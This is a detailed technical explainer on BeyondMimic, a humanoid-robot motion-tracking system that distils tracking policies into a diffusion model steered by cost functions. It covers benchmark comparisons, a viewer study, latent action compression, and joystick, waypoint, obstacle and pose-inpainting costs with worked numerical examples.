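The comparison with ASAP is the most informative about the gap between simulation and reality. ASAP's developers thought that agile motion required data from the real robot, which is expensive to collect. In CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, the project's co-lead Wenli Xiao explained that such data is noisy and scarce, so the group needed an efficient way to learn from it. BeyondMimic reproduced ASAP's best-known motion, a celebration, without using any real-robot data. This suggests that, at least for this motion, a good training setup can replace a correction learned on hardware.

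KungfuBot relied less on manual tuning than the comparison might suggest. According to *KungfuBot*, its training procedure automatically adjusts how much tracking error it tolerates as the policy improves. This would be like changing σ in BeyondMimic's reward during training, whereas Liao and colleagues keep σ fixed. KungfuBot also filters and corrects the motions before training, which helps when they break physical constraints.

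These results don't show that BeyondMimic moves better than the other three systems, because Liao and colleagues did not run the earlier systems on their own G1 or measure all four against the same recording. They note that the earlier work showed only single performances of the celebration and the side kick, but those systems may well be able to repeat them. The evidence that BeyondMimic saves labour is stronger. One set of training settings worked for motions that had previously taken three separate engineering efforts, and also for long recordings, which the earlier work did not include.

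### Harder motions in the revised paper

Liao and colleagues trained on about 2.5 hours of human motion for the revised paper, roughly twice the amount in the first preprint's simulation test. They ran 30 clips on the G1, about as many as in the first preprint, but the hardest motions were much harder and included aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks and flip-kicks.

During an aerial cartwheel, the robot can turn faster or slower by pulling in or spreading its limbs, but it cannot add height after takeoff. It must therefore produce the right forces within a fraction of a second at takeoff, which makes the motion a demanding test of how accurately the simulation models the motors and floor.

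The team passed this test using the manufacturer's figures for the robot, without system identification (measuring a particular machine and adjusting the simulation to match it). This strengthens the result from the ASAP comparison. Other laboratories with a G1 can start from the same figures, but the result may not hold for robots whose manufacturers publish less accurate ones.

The 30 clips are a small part of the 2.5-hour collection and may not be representative, although 商傳媒 describes them that way. A representative sample would include ordinary and awkward moments as often as they occur in the collection, and the team had good reason to show its most impressive motions. The full collection is better evidence of how widely the training method works in simulation than of how often the results work on a robot.

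### What 77 viewers preferred

In the first preprint, Liao and colleagues wrote that casual observers would instantly recognise the robot's movement styles, but they did not test this. In a study in the revised paper, 77 viewers compared BeyondMimic's walking and running with those of Unitree's built-in controller. They judged BeyondMimic's movement more human-like and natural in 70.8% of comparisons.

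Human judgment is a useful addition to tracking error because the two can disagree. A small tremor in the arms barely changes the average error but looks robotic, while a step that is ten centimetres too long may look natural. Both controllers move a Unitree robot, so viewers should not have favoured one because of the machine's appearance.

The preference is too large to be explained by chance. At least some of the 77 viewers must have judged more than one pair, because one vote each could not produce 70.8% (54 out of 77 is 70.1%, and 55 is 71.4%). One person's answers tend to resemble each other, but even if each viewer counts as only one independent vote, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which leaves the result well above 50%.

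The overall figure does not show how the preference varied by gait. If half the comparisons were of walking and half of running, BeyondMimic could have won 90% of the running comparisons and only 52% of the walking ones, or the reverse. The difference matters for a robot that will mostly walk. The study also leaves out the dances, kicks and cartwheels, although 商傳媒 reports the 70.8% as if it applied to all of BeyondMimic's movements.

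Unitree's controller was fairly easy to beat on this measure. BeyondMimic's tracking policies copied a person's recorded walk, while a built-in controller has to follow an operator's commands and keep the robot upright, so its designers have less reason to care whether the gait looks human. A comparison with another motion tracker, such as GMT or KungfuBot, would have shown whether BeyondMimic's method improves on other ways of copying people. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that copying a human recording usually makes a G1 look more human than its standard gait does.

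The viewers also judged tracked motion, in which the robot follows a recording. Their preference is evidence about the quality of the motion that goes into the merged model. A separate study would have to test whether the movement still looks as natural when that model follows a joystick.

### Tests by other groups

NVIDIA and several research groups have adopted parts of the recipe, so the original results probably didn't depend on something specific to one lab, but the success rates are still missing.

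Amadio and Hoffman's experiments are the closest to an independent test of BeyondMimic. They tested its design choices inside their own tracker, so their error figures do not measure the performance of BeyondMimic itself.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a success rate of only 23.81% for BeyondMimic on GenMimicBench, a simulated test of motion tracking. On walking motions from AMASS, a large motion-capture collection, it lists an average position error of 69.84 for the training set and 69.22 for the test set. Such errors are usually in millimetres, which would make both about seven centimetres.

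The low success rate does not necessarily contradict the 25 completed recordings out of 25. BeyondMimic normally trains a new policy for each recording, and testing one policy on many unfamiliar motions measures a different ability. The scores are a reason for caution about unfamiliar motions, but the listing omits the training settings, so they can't show how well the original training method works.

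The standard for motion tracking has also risen since the first preprint. Wang and colleagues tested OmniXtreme on motions they consider much harder than those in LAFAN1. *SuperMimic* reports that SONIC failed on 179 of 129,514 motions, or about one in 720, and that its own tracker failed on none after 9.8 hours of training on two graphics processors. SONIC and SuperMimic's tracker each use one policy for the whole collection, unlike BeyondMimic's first stage. By late 2026, completing 25 long recordings in simulation was therefore no longer remarkable, but an aerial cartwheel on a physical G1 was still a much stricter test.

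## Distilling the policies into one diffusion model

BeyondMimic's second stage trains a single model to reproduce the behaviour of many tracking policies, a process called distillation. The resulting model works without a reference motion. It takes the last few moments of the robot's movement and generates a plausible continuation, along with the motor commands that would produce it. Liao and colleagues describe the training as task-agnostic because the data has no goal labels. The model learns how the robot can move, and the operator supplies a goal later through a cost function.

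### Recording the policies in simulation

Motion-capture recordings alone aren't enough to train such a model, because they contain no motor commands. Liao and colleagues therefore run the trained tracking policies in a simulator and record the robot's state (where its body is and how it is moving) and the action (the target joint positions the policy outputs) at every time step. For the first preprint, they used various walking motions from LAFAN1 and AMASS. A training example can start at any time step, so one minute of simulated walking at 25 time steps a second gives about 1,500 overlapping examples.

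If the policies always ran undisturbed, the data would contain almost only good walking. A model trained on it would still make small errors, and each error would put the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the data. The next command would be a little worse, and within a second or two the robot could fall.

PDP, a diffusion controller for animated characters that Truong and others published in 2024, dealt with this by disturbing the character while recording the trained policies, so the data also showed how the policies recover. For example, if a push tips the character to the left, the policy steps left to regain balance, and the model learns to take that step whenever the body leans that way.

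BeyondMimic collects data in much the same way as Diffuse-CLoC, but it also varies the simulated physics while recording. Liao and colleagues call this a key difference from the two earlier systems, which only had to control animated characters.

A diffusion model also responds more slowly than a tracking policy. It needs about 20 milliseconds to generate a trajectory, and in that time a knee bending at 300 degrees per second moves six degrees, so the robot's posture has changed by the time the command arrives. Liao and colleagues therefore delay the actions by varying amounts while training the tracking policies, so that the recorded commands come from policies that have learned to keep the robot balanced despite the delay.

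The merged model does not control the robot while the team collects this data, so the data can miss situations that would arise only from the model's own mistakes. Ye, Gao and colleagues address this problem in a more recent G1 controller (*PredActor*, 2026). They first collect disturbed runs of a tracking policy, as BeyondMimic does, and train a model on them. They then let the model control the simulated robot and use the tracking policy to demonstrate how to continue the recorded motion from the states the model reaches. They add these demonstrations to the training data and repeat the cycle.

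This method is a form of dataset aggregation (DAgger), which *UniTracker* (2025) also uses to distil a humanoid tracking policy. It covers the model's own errors more directly but requires new simulations for every model. With BeyondMimic's approach, engineers can record one dataset and train any number of models on it. The first preprint doesn't compare the two methods.

### Why states and actions belong together

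An operator's goal describes the robot's state. This goal is hard to compare with motor commands because a command's effect depends on the situation. For example, straightening the knee pushes the body up if the foot is on the floor, but only swings the shin if the foot is in the air.

PDP generates only actions, so its output contains no predicted positions or velocities to compare with the goal. Simulating each candidate sequence of actions would provide them, but the simulation would have to include every contact with the floor and be repeated throughout denoising. A model that generates only states can be steered, but it brings back the planning-control gap.

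Diffuser denoised states and actions together as parts of one trajectory. Diffuse-CLoC combined this idea with PDP's more robust training data, and BeyondMimic adopted the combined method for a real robot.

Diffuse-CLoC also contributed an arrangement of the network, which is a transformer. A transformer computes each part of its output by drawing on other parts of the sequence, and its designers can restrict which parts it uses. According to Ye and colleagues, who reuse this arrangement, each predicted state draws on all the other states but no actions, while each action draws only on states and actions up to its own moment.

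The restriction makes the states a plan that the actions follow. If the robot needs to be left of a pillar half a second from now, that requirement can affect all the earlier states, including the one from which the model computes the next action, so the robot can start turning before it reaches the pillar. Errors in the predicted actions can't disturb the plan, because the states don't depend on the actions.

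The RAI Institute, where researchers developed Diffuse-CLoC, reports that the system jumped over obstacles in 71% of simulated attempts, compared with 22% for a motion planner with a separate tracking policy. This is good evidence that generating states and actions together can work better than generating them separately. However, the test compared complete systems, so part of the difference could come from the quality of that planner or tracker.

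Predicting states also gives the network more to learn, which could make its actions worse. *PredActor* compares a diffusion model that predicts both states and actions with one that generates only actions. In simulation, the model that also predicted states followed text instructions better, scoring 0.539 against 0.424 on a measure of how well the motion matched the text. It survived pushes slightly less often (51.1% against 56.3%). If the same holds for BeyondMimic, predicting states makes it only slightly less robust and lets an operator steer it.

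### Training the model to remove noise

The model generates a trajectory, a short sequence of future actions and states:

τ_t = [a_t, s_(t+1), a_(t+1), …, s_(t+H), a_(t+H)]

Here t is the current time step, a is an action, s is a state, and H is the horizon, the number of steps the model looks ahead. The model also receives a history of recent states and actions:

O_t = [s_(t−N), a_(t−N), …, s_t]

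where N is the number of past steps. The history ends with the robot's current state, and the trajectory begins with the action to take next.

The loss measures how far the network is from recovering a recorded trajectory after the training procedure has added noise to it:

L = MSE(x_θ(τ_t^k, O_t, k), τ_t)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. τ_t is the clean trajectory, and τ_t^k is the same trajectory with noise at level k, where a higher k means more noise. x_θ is the network's estimate of the clean trajectory, and θ is the set of network parameters that training adjusts to reduce L.

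In BeyondMimic, k consists of two noise levels, one for the states and one for the actions. Some training examples therefore have almost clean states and mostly noisy actions, so the network must infer which commands would produce the movement. Other examples have mostly noisy states and almost clean actions.

To generate a new trajectory, the system starts from random noise and repeatedly applies this update:

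τ_t^(k−1) = α_k · (τ_t^k − γ_k · ε_θ(τ_t^k, O_t, k) + n)

ε_θ is the noise that the network's estimate implies, found by comparing the noisy trajectory with the estimated clean one. The coefficient γ_k sets how much of that noise to remove, and α_k rescales the result. The last term, n, is a small amount of fresh random noise with variance σ_k². Engineers fix α_k, γ_k and σ_k in advance for each noise level.

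For example, suppose one number in the trajectory is a forward velocity of 1.0. At a certain noise level, the procedure multiplies this number by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a random draw. If the draw is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The network receives only the noisy value, the history and the noise level. If it estimates that the clean value was 0.9, its error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error in training.

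When the system generates a trajectory, the same estimate implies a random draw of (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.6, or about 0.63. If each step removes a modest amount of noise, suitable values at this noise level are γ_k = 0.167 and α_k = 1.054. The update then gives 1.054 × (1.1 − 0.167 × 0.63), or about 1.05, before the system adds fresh noise. The network makes a new estimate from this slightly cleaner trajectory. Because each step moves only part of the way, the system can correct a wrong early estimate, and a cost function can influence the movement before it is settled.

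### The model in the first preprint

The first preprint's model is small enough to run many times a second.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Past steps in the history (N) | 4 |
| Future steps in the trajectory (H) | 16 |
| Future steps with trained actions | 8 |
| Denoising steps | 20 |
| Network | Transformer with 6 layers |
| Parameters | 19.95 million |
| Training motions | Walking only |

Ye and colleagues list BeyondMimic's control rate as 25 steps a second. At that rate, the 16 future steps last 0.64 seconds, which matches the horizon in the revised paper, and the four past steps last 0.16 seconds. That history is long enough to show which leg is swinging forward, but not what the robot was doing a few seconds earlier.

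The loss ignores actions beyond the first eight steps. The preprint gives no reason, but the robot will have replaced those later commands before it needs them, and the right command half a second from now depends on bumps and slips that haven't happened yet. The later states are still useful because an obstacle cost depends on where the robot is heading.

In the first preprint, the model ran on a laptop graphics chip in a separate computer. Ye and colleagues list the same type of chip as on board the robot, but they may be describing the revised system.

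The history contains the G1's full states, including its velocity and the positions of its body parts, so errors in estimating these states become errors in the model's input. Liao and colleagues used the external motion-capture system to reduce these errors in their tests.

Later work avoids this dependence by using different information for the model's input and its training target. *SCDP* (Carroll, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a history of readings from the robot's own sensors but still trains it to predict future states that only the simulator can measure exactly. *PredActor* does much the same. Both models still learn to predict the whole body's movement, but they don't need an exact description of it as input.

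### Body positions or joint angles

The state can describe the robot's posture in two main ways. It can list the angle and speed of every joint, or the position and velocity of every body part in space. Liao and colleagues trained a model with each kind of state. Both kinds also included the position, velocity and orientation of the robot's base.

The joint-angle model performed much worse than the body-position model, even though its state is more compact. For a G1 with 29 joints connecting 30 body parts, joint angles give a state of 67 numbers, compared with 189 for body positions. Joint angles can also describe the posture more completely, since a forearm can twist about its own length without its position changing.

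| Test | Body positions | Joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with disturbances | 100% | 72% |
| Joystick control | 80% | 0% |

The team ran each test 50 times. In the walking test, the simulated robot walked for 15 seconds while the simulator abruptly changed its velocity once a second, by up to half a metre per second. The joystick test consisted of commands to go forward, go backward, turn left and turn right, each for three seconds. A run failed if the robot didn't follow the commands or lost its balance.

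Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that add up along the limbs. Suppose a straight leg has a thigh and shin of 30 centimetres each, and the predicted hip and knee angles are both off by three degrees in the same direction. The hip error moves the foot by about 3.1 centimetres and the knee error adds another 1.6, for a total of 4.7. A model that predicts body positions can also misplace the knee by 1.6 centimetres, but that error doesn't carry over to the foot.

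The tracking policies' reward measures errors in space for much the same reason. The problem is worse in a diffusion model because its predictions guide its actions. If the model predicts that the foot is five centimetres higher than it really is, it may command the leg as if it were still swinging after the foot has landed.

This explanation fits the walking results, but the complete failure under joystick control probably has a second cause. The joint-angle model already fell in 28% of runs when it only had to keep walking. Steering pushes it towards movements less common in its training data, where its predictions are worse. The team reports that the model failed quickly and abruptly even after careful tuning.

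With 50 runs per test, the differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain. A robot that survives all 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from the high sixties to the high eighties. Liao and colleagues also note that body positions need a larger network, so some of the advantage may have come from the network's size. To isolate the effect of accumulated errors, they would have had to compare networks of equal size and measure how far each one misplaced the hands and feet.

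### Compressing the motor commands

The merged model in the revised paper also covers running and cartwheels. For this version, Liao and colleagues switched from generating motor commands directly to using what they call a "unified latent diffusion model". According to 商傳媒, a network called a variational autoencoder first compresses the robot's motor commands, and the diffusion model then works with the compressed versions.

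An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a command into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a command. Because the latent is shorter than the command, the networks have to learn patterns in the commands. For example, hip, knee and ankle targets tend to change together during a step, so a few numbers can describe much of what all three are doing.

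The variational kind makes the encoder slightly imprecise on purpose. For each number in the latent, the encoder produces an average μ and a spread σ, and training draws a value at random from that range. In its standard form, the loss has two parts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + β · ½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Here a is the original command and â is the decoder's reconstruction, so the first part penalises differences between them. The sum in the second part runs over all the numbers in the latent. It is zero when every average is 0 and every spread is 1, and grows as they move away from those values. The weight β balances the two parts.

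Without the second part, the encoder could give each command an isolated code with almost no spread, and a code between two commands might decode to nonsense. The penalty makes the codes overlap. Because the same code could then come from several commands, the decoder has to produce similar commands for similar codes. If β is too high, though, the codes overlap so much that the decoder loses details it needs for a difficult movement.

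According to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), engineers usually train the autoencoder first and the generative model second, with a separate loss for each stage. In BeyondMimic, the latents replace the actions in the trajectory, so the diffusion model generates future states and latents together. A decoder then converts the latents into motor commands. The states still describe the body's movement in space, so an operator can define goals in terms of positions and velocities.

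The decoder can also output the robot's actions directly. In *UniTracker*, the autoencoder is part of the policy and learns to reproduce the actions of a trained teacher policy. The decoder in such controllers commonly receives the robot's current posture and velocity along with the latent. The same latent can then represent "keep pushing off with the left leg" while the exact joint targets depend on how the robot is standing.

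Liao and colleagues tested whether the latents mattered by having models with and without them perform a cartwheel in simulation. The model with latents succeeded 95% of the time, and the one without succeeded 5%. Those percentages imply roughly 20 attempts or more per model, and even with 20, the difference would be far too large to be chance. This test is also more informative than comparing the two versions of the paper, because the training motions changed between versions as well.

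Latents might help partly because the raw commands are hard to predict. BeyondMimic's joints are soft, so a target joint position mainly serves to produce torque, and it can change sharply when a hand or foot hits the floor. Separately trained policies may also use different commands in similar situations. Compression could reduce these differences and give the diffusion model a simpler pattern to learn.

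Latents may also make the diffusion model's errors less harmful. A small error in a latent should still decode to a coordinated command, because the decoder was trained on commands that worked. An equal error spread across 29 joint targets could push the hip and knee in conflicting directions. The robot can often recover from such a conflict at the next step when walking, but it has very little time to do so halfway through a cartwheel.

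Another possible benefit is efficiency. *Executing Your Commands via Motion Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) argued that a compact latent space speeds up training and greatly reduces computation. But that system compressed whole sequences of human motion for animation, and a G1 command has only 29 numbers, so BeyondMimic probably saves less.

The improvement might come more from the decoder than from the compression. If the decoder receives up-to-date sensor readings, it can adjust a command that the diffusion model based on slightly older ones, which would be especially useful in fast movements. The cartwheel comparison can't separate these explanations, because the model without latents loses all the possible benefits together. Testing an equally large decoder without compression would help separate them, as would testing a decoder that receives only the latent.

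The comparison also tests whether the model can perform a difficult skill, but not 商傳媒's claim that it moves fluidly from one skill to another. A robot could complete 95% of its cartwheels and still have trouble starting one from a walk.

*PredActor*, a later system, generates commands directly instead of using latents. To address jerky commands without a separate autoencoder, it adds a term to the training loss that penalises errors in how each command changes from the one before. Its model controlled a physical G1 at 50 steps a second using only the robot's onboard computer, so direct generation can work on a real humanoid. However, BeyondMimic's 5% result suggests that direct generation becomes much harder when the movements include cartwheels.

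## Giving the model a new task through a cost function

Without a task, the merged model continues the robot's current movement in a way that its training data makes likely. To give it a task, an engineer writes a cost function, a formula that assigns lower numbers to predicted trajectories that serve the task better. At every denoising step, the software calculates which small changes to the trajectory would lower its cost and shifts the trajectory accordingly. The network's parameters stay the same, so a new task needs only a new cost function.

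### From a cost to a push

Liao and colleagues derive this method, called guidance, from Bayes' rule. Training has given the model p(τ), the probability of a trajectory τ given the robot's recent history. The operator wants trajectories that are probable given the task as well. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(τ | task) = p(task | τ) · p(τ) / p(task)

The term p(task | τ) measures how well a trajectory fits the task. The team sets it proportional to exp(−G(τ)), where G is the cost, so each extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7. The term p(task) is the same for every trajectory and doesn't affect the comparison between them. This leaves

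p(τ | task) ∝ p(τ) · exp(−G(τ))

For example, suppose the operator wants the robot to go left, and there are only three possible movements.

| Movement | Probability under the model | Cost | Probability × exp(−cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight on | 0.3 | 2 | 0.041 |
| Curve to the left while walking | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Glide left without moving the legs | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 |

On its own, the model would generate the straight walk three times as often as the curve. With the cost included, it generates the curve about 71% of the time. The glide serves the task just as well as the curve, but the model still almost never generates it because nothing like it appears in the training data.

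A real trajectory consists of thousands of numbers, so the software can't list the options in a table. It uses slopes instead. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the slope of the sum is

∇ log p(τ | task) = ∇ log p(τ) − ∇G(τ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to every number in the trajectory. Guidance adds the two terms on the right. The first points towards more probable trajectories, and the trained network already supplies it, because removing the noise the network estimates moves the trajectory in that direction. The second points towards lower cost, and the software can calculate it from the cost formula alone.

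In practice this sum is only approximate. The cost applies to a finished trajectory, but halfway through denoising the trajectory is still noisy, so the distance from a foot to a chair means little. Ye and colleagues therefore calculate the cost's slope from the network's current estimate of the clean states. This estimate can be misleading when several different movements are still possible. If the robot could pass a pillar on either side, the estimate may be an average path that runs through the pillar, which has a high cost even though both real options have a low one.

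*UniPhys* (2025), a guided diffusion controller for animated characters, reduces this problem by averaging the guidance over several random samples. Using two samples raised its success rate at reaching a goal from 26% to 82%, and using five raised it further but made the controller slower. The first preprint of BeyondMimic does not mention this kind of averaging. The effect may differ in size in another model, but the result shows that how a system estimates the slope can matter as much as the cost function.

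The costs in BeyondMimic depend only on predicted states, so they don't change the motor commands directly. Ye and colleagues explain that in their similar system, a cost adjusts the predicted states but not the current prediction of the commands. At the next denoising step, the network uses the adjusted states to predict commands that match them. An adjustment at the final step therefore comes too late to affect the commands. BeyondMimic uses 20 denoising steps, so only adjustments in the first 19 can affect them.

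### Following a joystick

The joystick cost is half the squared difference between the robot's predicted velocity and the velocity that the operator commands, added up over the predicted steps:

G_joystick = ½ · Σ ‖v − v_target‖²

Here v is the horizontal velocity of the robot's base. If the model predicts 0.6 metres per second straight ahead and the operator commands 1.0, the cost of that step is ½ × 0.4², or 0.08. The slope of the cost is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so guidance pushes the predicted velocity up with a strength of 0.4. The push falls to 0.1 when the prediction reaches 0.9, disappears at 1.0, and reverses above that.

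The same push acts only on the velocity at each of the 16 future time steps. A faster walk also needs longer or quicker strides, a different lean and stronger push-offs. The network adds these changes during the remaining denoising steps, because in its training data high velocities occur together with the movements that produce them.

The formula also doesn't specify which way the robot should face. If the operator commands a velocity to the left, the robot could turn and walk forwards or keep facing ahead and sidestep, and both would have the same cost. The choice depends on which movement is more probable under the model. An engineer can influence it by adding a term for heading. The RAI Institute describes a similar approach for Diffuse-CLoC, where extra constraints on velocity and heading refined the style of a character following a path.

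### Stopping at a waypoint

A waypoint is a spot on the floor where the robot should go and stop. A cost based only on distance would attract the robot to the spot but give it no reason to slow down on the way. Liao and colleagues therefore use one term for position and another for speed, with weights that depend on the distance d to the target:

G_waypoint = Σ [(1 − e^(−2d)) · ‖p − p_target‖² + e^(−2d) · ‖v‖²]

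Here p is the robot's predicted position. Almost all the weight is on position when the robot is far from the target, and it shifts to speed as the robot approaches. The last two columns of the table below give the resulting pushes for a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance (m) | Weight on position | Weight on speed | Pull towards the target | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 5.99 | 0.004 |
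| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.07 |

When the target is 3 metres away, the robot can't reach it within the 0.64 seconds that the model predicts. The cost still works because it only has to rank trajectories. A trajectory that ends 2.4 metres from the target has a lower cost than one that ends 2.6 metres away, so the robot moves closer with every new prediction.

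The software treats d in the weights as a fixed number when it calculates the slope. Otherwise, the slope would include a push away from the target for a fast robot, because speed has less weight farther away and the speed penalty would fall. At 0.2 metres from the target and a speed of 0.8 metres per second, this push would be 0.86, compared with a pull of 0.19 towards the target.

The formula suits tasks like "stand about here" better than precise positioning. The pull fades quickly near the target and is only 0.04 at a distance of 10 centimetres, so it barely pushes a robot that stops slightly short to take another step. Like the joystick cost, the formula doesn't specify the final heading. The corresponding cost in *UniPhys* includes a term that turns the character towards the goal, which helps it reach the goal faster.

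### Keeping clear of obstacles

To avoid obstacles, the software must calculate how close each part of the robot would come to the nearest object. Liao and colleagues use a signed distance field, a function that gives the distance from any point in the room to the nearest surface, with positive values outside an object and negative values inside it. The field also shows which way to move to increase the distance.

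The team approximates each body part by a sphere. The clearance x is the signed distance at the centre of the sphere minus its radius. If the centre of the torso is 0.65 metres from a chair and its sphere has a radius of 0.15 metres, the clearance is 0.5 metres. A barrier function then converts the clearance into a cost:

B(x) = −ln(x) if x ≥ δ

B(x) = −ln(δ) + ½ · [((x − 2δ) / δ)² − 1] if x < δ

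The total cost is the sum of B over the body parts and predicted steps. The constant δ is the clearance at which the formula switches from a logarithm to a parabola. The values below are for δ = 0.1 metres.

| Clearance (m) | Cost | Push away from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0 (touching) | 3.80 | 20 |
| −0.1 (inside the object) | 6.30 | 30 |

The logarithm alone would become infinite at contact and be undefined inside the object. That would be a problem because a diffusion model starts from random noise, so its first trajectory may well run straight through the chair. The parabola gives such a trajectory a finite cost and a strong push outwards. The two curves meet at δ with the same cost and slope, so the push doesn't jump when a body part crosses that distance.

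Because each body part has its own clearance, the push can act on one limb. If only the left hand would hit a shelf, the hand gets the strongest push, and the network may produce a movement that draws in the arm without changing the robot's path. A cost that treated the whole robot as one wide cylinder would make the robot take a detour. The finer description takes more computation, since with 30 body parts and 16 future steps, the software must look up 480 distances at every denoising step, or 9,600 for each trajectory.

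The logarithm has no cut-off, so an obstacle still pushes with a strength of 0.5 on a body part 2 metres away. This hardly matters in an open room, but in a cluttered one an engineer might want the cost to stop changing beyond a certain distance, so that distant objects don't influence the robot's gait.

### Serving two costs at once

To give the robot two tasks at once, the engineer adds their costs. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so the pushes add too. In terms of probability, exp(−G₁ − G₂) equals exp(−G₁) · exp(−G₂), so a trajectory scores well overall only if it is plausible, makes progress towards the waypoint and stays clear of obstacles.

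For example, suppose a waypoint is 2 metres ahead and a pillar stands slightly to the right of the direct path. Counting only the torso, the waypoint pulls forwards with a strength of 3.9. At a clearance of 0.25 metres, the pillar pushes directly away from its nearest point with a strength of 4, which here amounts to 3.2 backwards and 2.4 to the left. The total is 0.7 forwards and 2.4 to the left, so the predicted path bends around the pillar while still advancing, even though no part of the software has planned a route.

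If the pillar stood exactly in the way, it would not push the robot sideways. The two pushes would cancel at a clearance of about 25 centimetres, and the cost alone would leave the robot standing there. In practice, the random noise at the start usually puts the trajectory slightly to one side, and the obstacle cost then pushes it further that way. A long wall is harder because the way round it may lie far outside the 0.64 seconds the model predicts.

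The waypoint and obstacle costs can conflict, for example if somebody puts a chair on the waypoint, so that the target lies 10 centimetres inside the chair's surface. If both costs have a weight of 1 and only the torso counts, their pushes balance when the torso is about 66 centimetres from the chair. Reducing the obstacle cost's weight to 0.1 moves this balance point to about 20 centimetres. The weights therefore determine the compromise, but neither cost function indicates that the task has become impossible.

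This kind of obstacle avoidance also does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision. The waypoint's pull grows with distance. At 10 metres it reaches 20, which equals the obstacle's push on a single body part at the moment of contact, and at greater distances it could exceed that push. The combined push is stronger when several body parts are near the obstacle, and an engineer could also split a long route into nearer waypoints or give the obstacle cost more weight. All of these only make a collision less likely, so a hard safety limit would need a separate mechanism that checks the commands.

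Adding costs had already worked well with simulated characters. In *Diffuse-CLoC* (2025), the same model used waypoints and obstacle costs to guide characters around other moving characters, over barriers and under them. According to the RAI Institute, a character jumped between platforms guided only by a waypoint on each one and a cost for passing through solid objects. In a single run, it then followed a path, crossed platforms and reached a waypoint behind a group of cylinders. The simulated characters had perfect knowledge of their surroundings, while BeyondMimic gets the equivalent information for its obstacle cost from the external motion-capture system.

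### Filling in a motion from a few poses

The revised paper adds motion inpainting to the tasks. An animator or operator specifies a few poses, or the positions of a few body parts, and when the body should reach them. The model generates the movement in between. The term comes from image editing, where inpainting fills in a missing part of a picture to fit the rest.

There are two common ways to impose the specified poses. The software can overwrite the corresponding numbers at every denoising step, so that the network has to build the rest of the trajectory around them. *Diffuse-CLoC* lists inpainting of this sort separately from its cost-guided tasks. The alternative is to treat the poses as another cost and use guidance, which is the mechanism that Liao and colleagues name in the abstract of the revised paper. The simplest such cost has the same form as the joystick's:

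G_pose = ½ · Σ ‖p_b − p_b,target‖²

The sum covers only the body parts b and moments that the operator specifies. If the right hand should be at a height of 1.0 metre 0.48 seconds from now and the model predicts 0.8 metres, guidance raises the predicted hand at that moment with a strength of 0.2. At 25 steps a second, that moment is the twelfth predicted step. In the next control cycle it becomes the eleventh, and so on until the moment arrives.

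A trajectory can partly satisfy a cost, whereas overwriting forces it to contain the specified value. For example, a 1.3-metre robot can't reach a hand position 2 metres above the floor while standing. If an operator asked for that position, guidance would raise the hand as far as is plausible under the model, or further if the guidance is strong. Overwriting would put the impossible position into the trajectory, and the network would have to generate actions for it.

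Sparse goals like these can also be too weak. In the first preprint's trajectory format, the position of one hand at one moment accounts for three of the 3,024 numbers that describe the future states. Karunratanakul, Preechakul and colleagues (2023) found in *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* that when only a few values are guided, a diffusion model tends to remove them as noise because they disagree with the values around them. The researchers addressed this by spreading the guidance over more of the motion. For a hand target, this could mean also guiding the hand in the steps just before the target moment, or moving the whole body closer to the target.

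Ye and colleagues try to give the important parts of the state more influence from the start. They use a fixed transformation that expands their model's 192-number description of the robot to 384 numbers and gives some components more weight. The network then has to reproduce those components in several places, which should make it less likely to treat a change to them as noise.

The short horizon also limits inpainting. A pose that the robot should reach in two seconds lies outside the 0.64-second trajectory, so the pose cost can't influence the movement for the first 1.36 seconds. By then, the robot might be in the wrong place or standing on the wrong foot. To make the robot prepare earlier, an operator has to specify intermediate poses or use a waypoint to bring it into position.

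Other instructions are hard to express as positions. "Walk like an elderly person" combines posture, rhythm and speed in a way that would be tedious to write as a formula. For such instructions, Ye and colleagues use classifier-free guidance. They train the model with text labels but sometimes leave the labels out. At run time, the software compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. This method handles descriptions that a cost function can't, but only for behaviour labelled in the training data. Their system combines it with a cost function, which it still needs to reach a new destination.

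### One control cycle

The model generates a short trajectory, uses the beginning, and then generates another from new measurements, rather than planning the complete route in advance. In the first preprint, one cycle works as follows.

1. The software collects the robot's current state and the states and actions of the last four steps.
2. It reads the joystick or converts the waypoint and obstacles into the robot's own frame of reference, since the predicted positions are relative to where the robot is now.
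3. It fills the future states and actions with random noise.
4. It applies the network 20 times. At each denoising step, a program library called CppAD calculates the slope of the cost, and the software combines this slope with the network's own update.
5. The robot carries out the first part of the action sequence while the computer begins the next trajectory.

CppAD computes slopes automatically from the cost function's code, so an engineer can define a new task by writing a formula in a few lines, without deriving its slope by hand. The formula must be smooth enough to have a useful slope. A cost of 1 for touching the chair and 0 for missing it wouldn't show which way to move, so the obstacle cost starts to rise well before contact.

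Generating a trajectory takes about 20 milliseconds, or roughly one millisecond per denoising step. In the first preprint, the external computer has an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Mobile laptop graphics chip. The model runs in its own thread, so the rest of the control software continues to run and the robot keeps following the previous trajectory during the calculation.

According to Ye and colleagues, the revised system runs the calculation on the same type of chip, carried on the robot. This still takes about 20 milliseconds, half of each 40-millisecond control step. The latent decoder runs on an ordinary processor in sync with the control loop.

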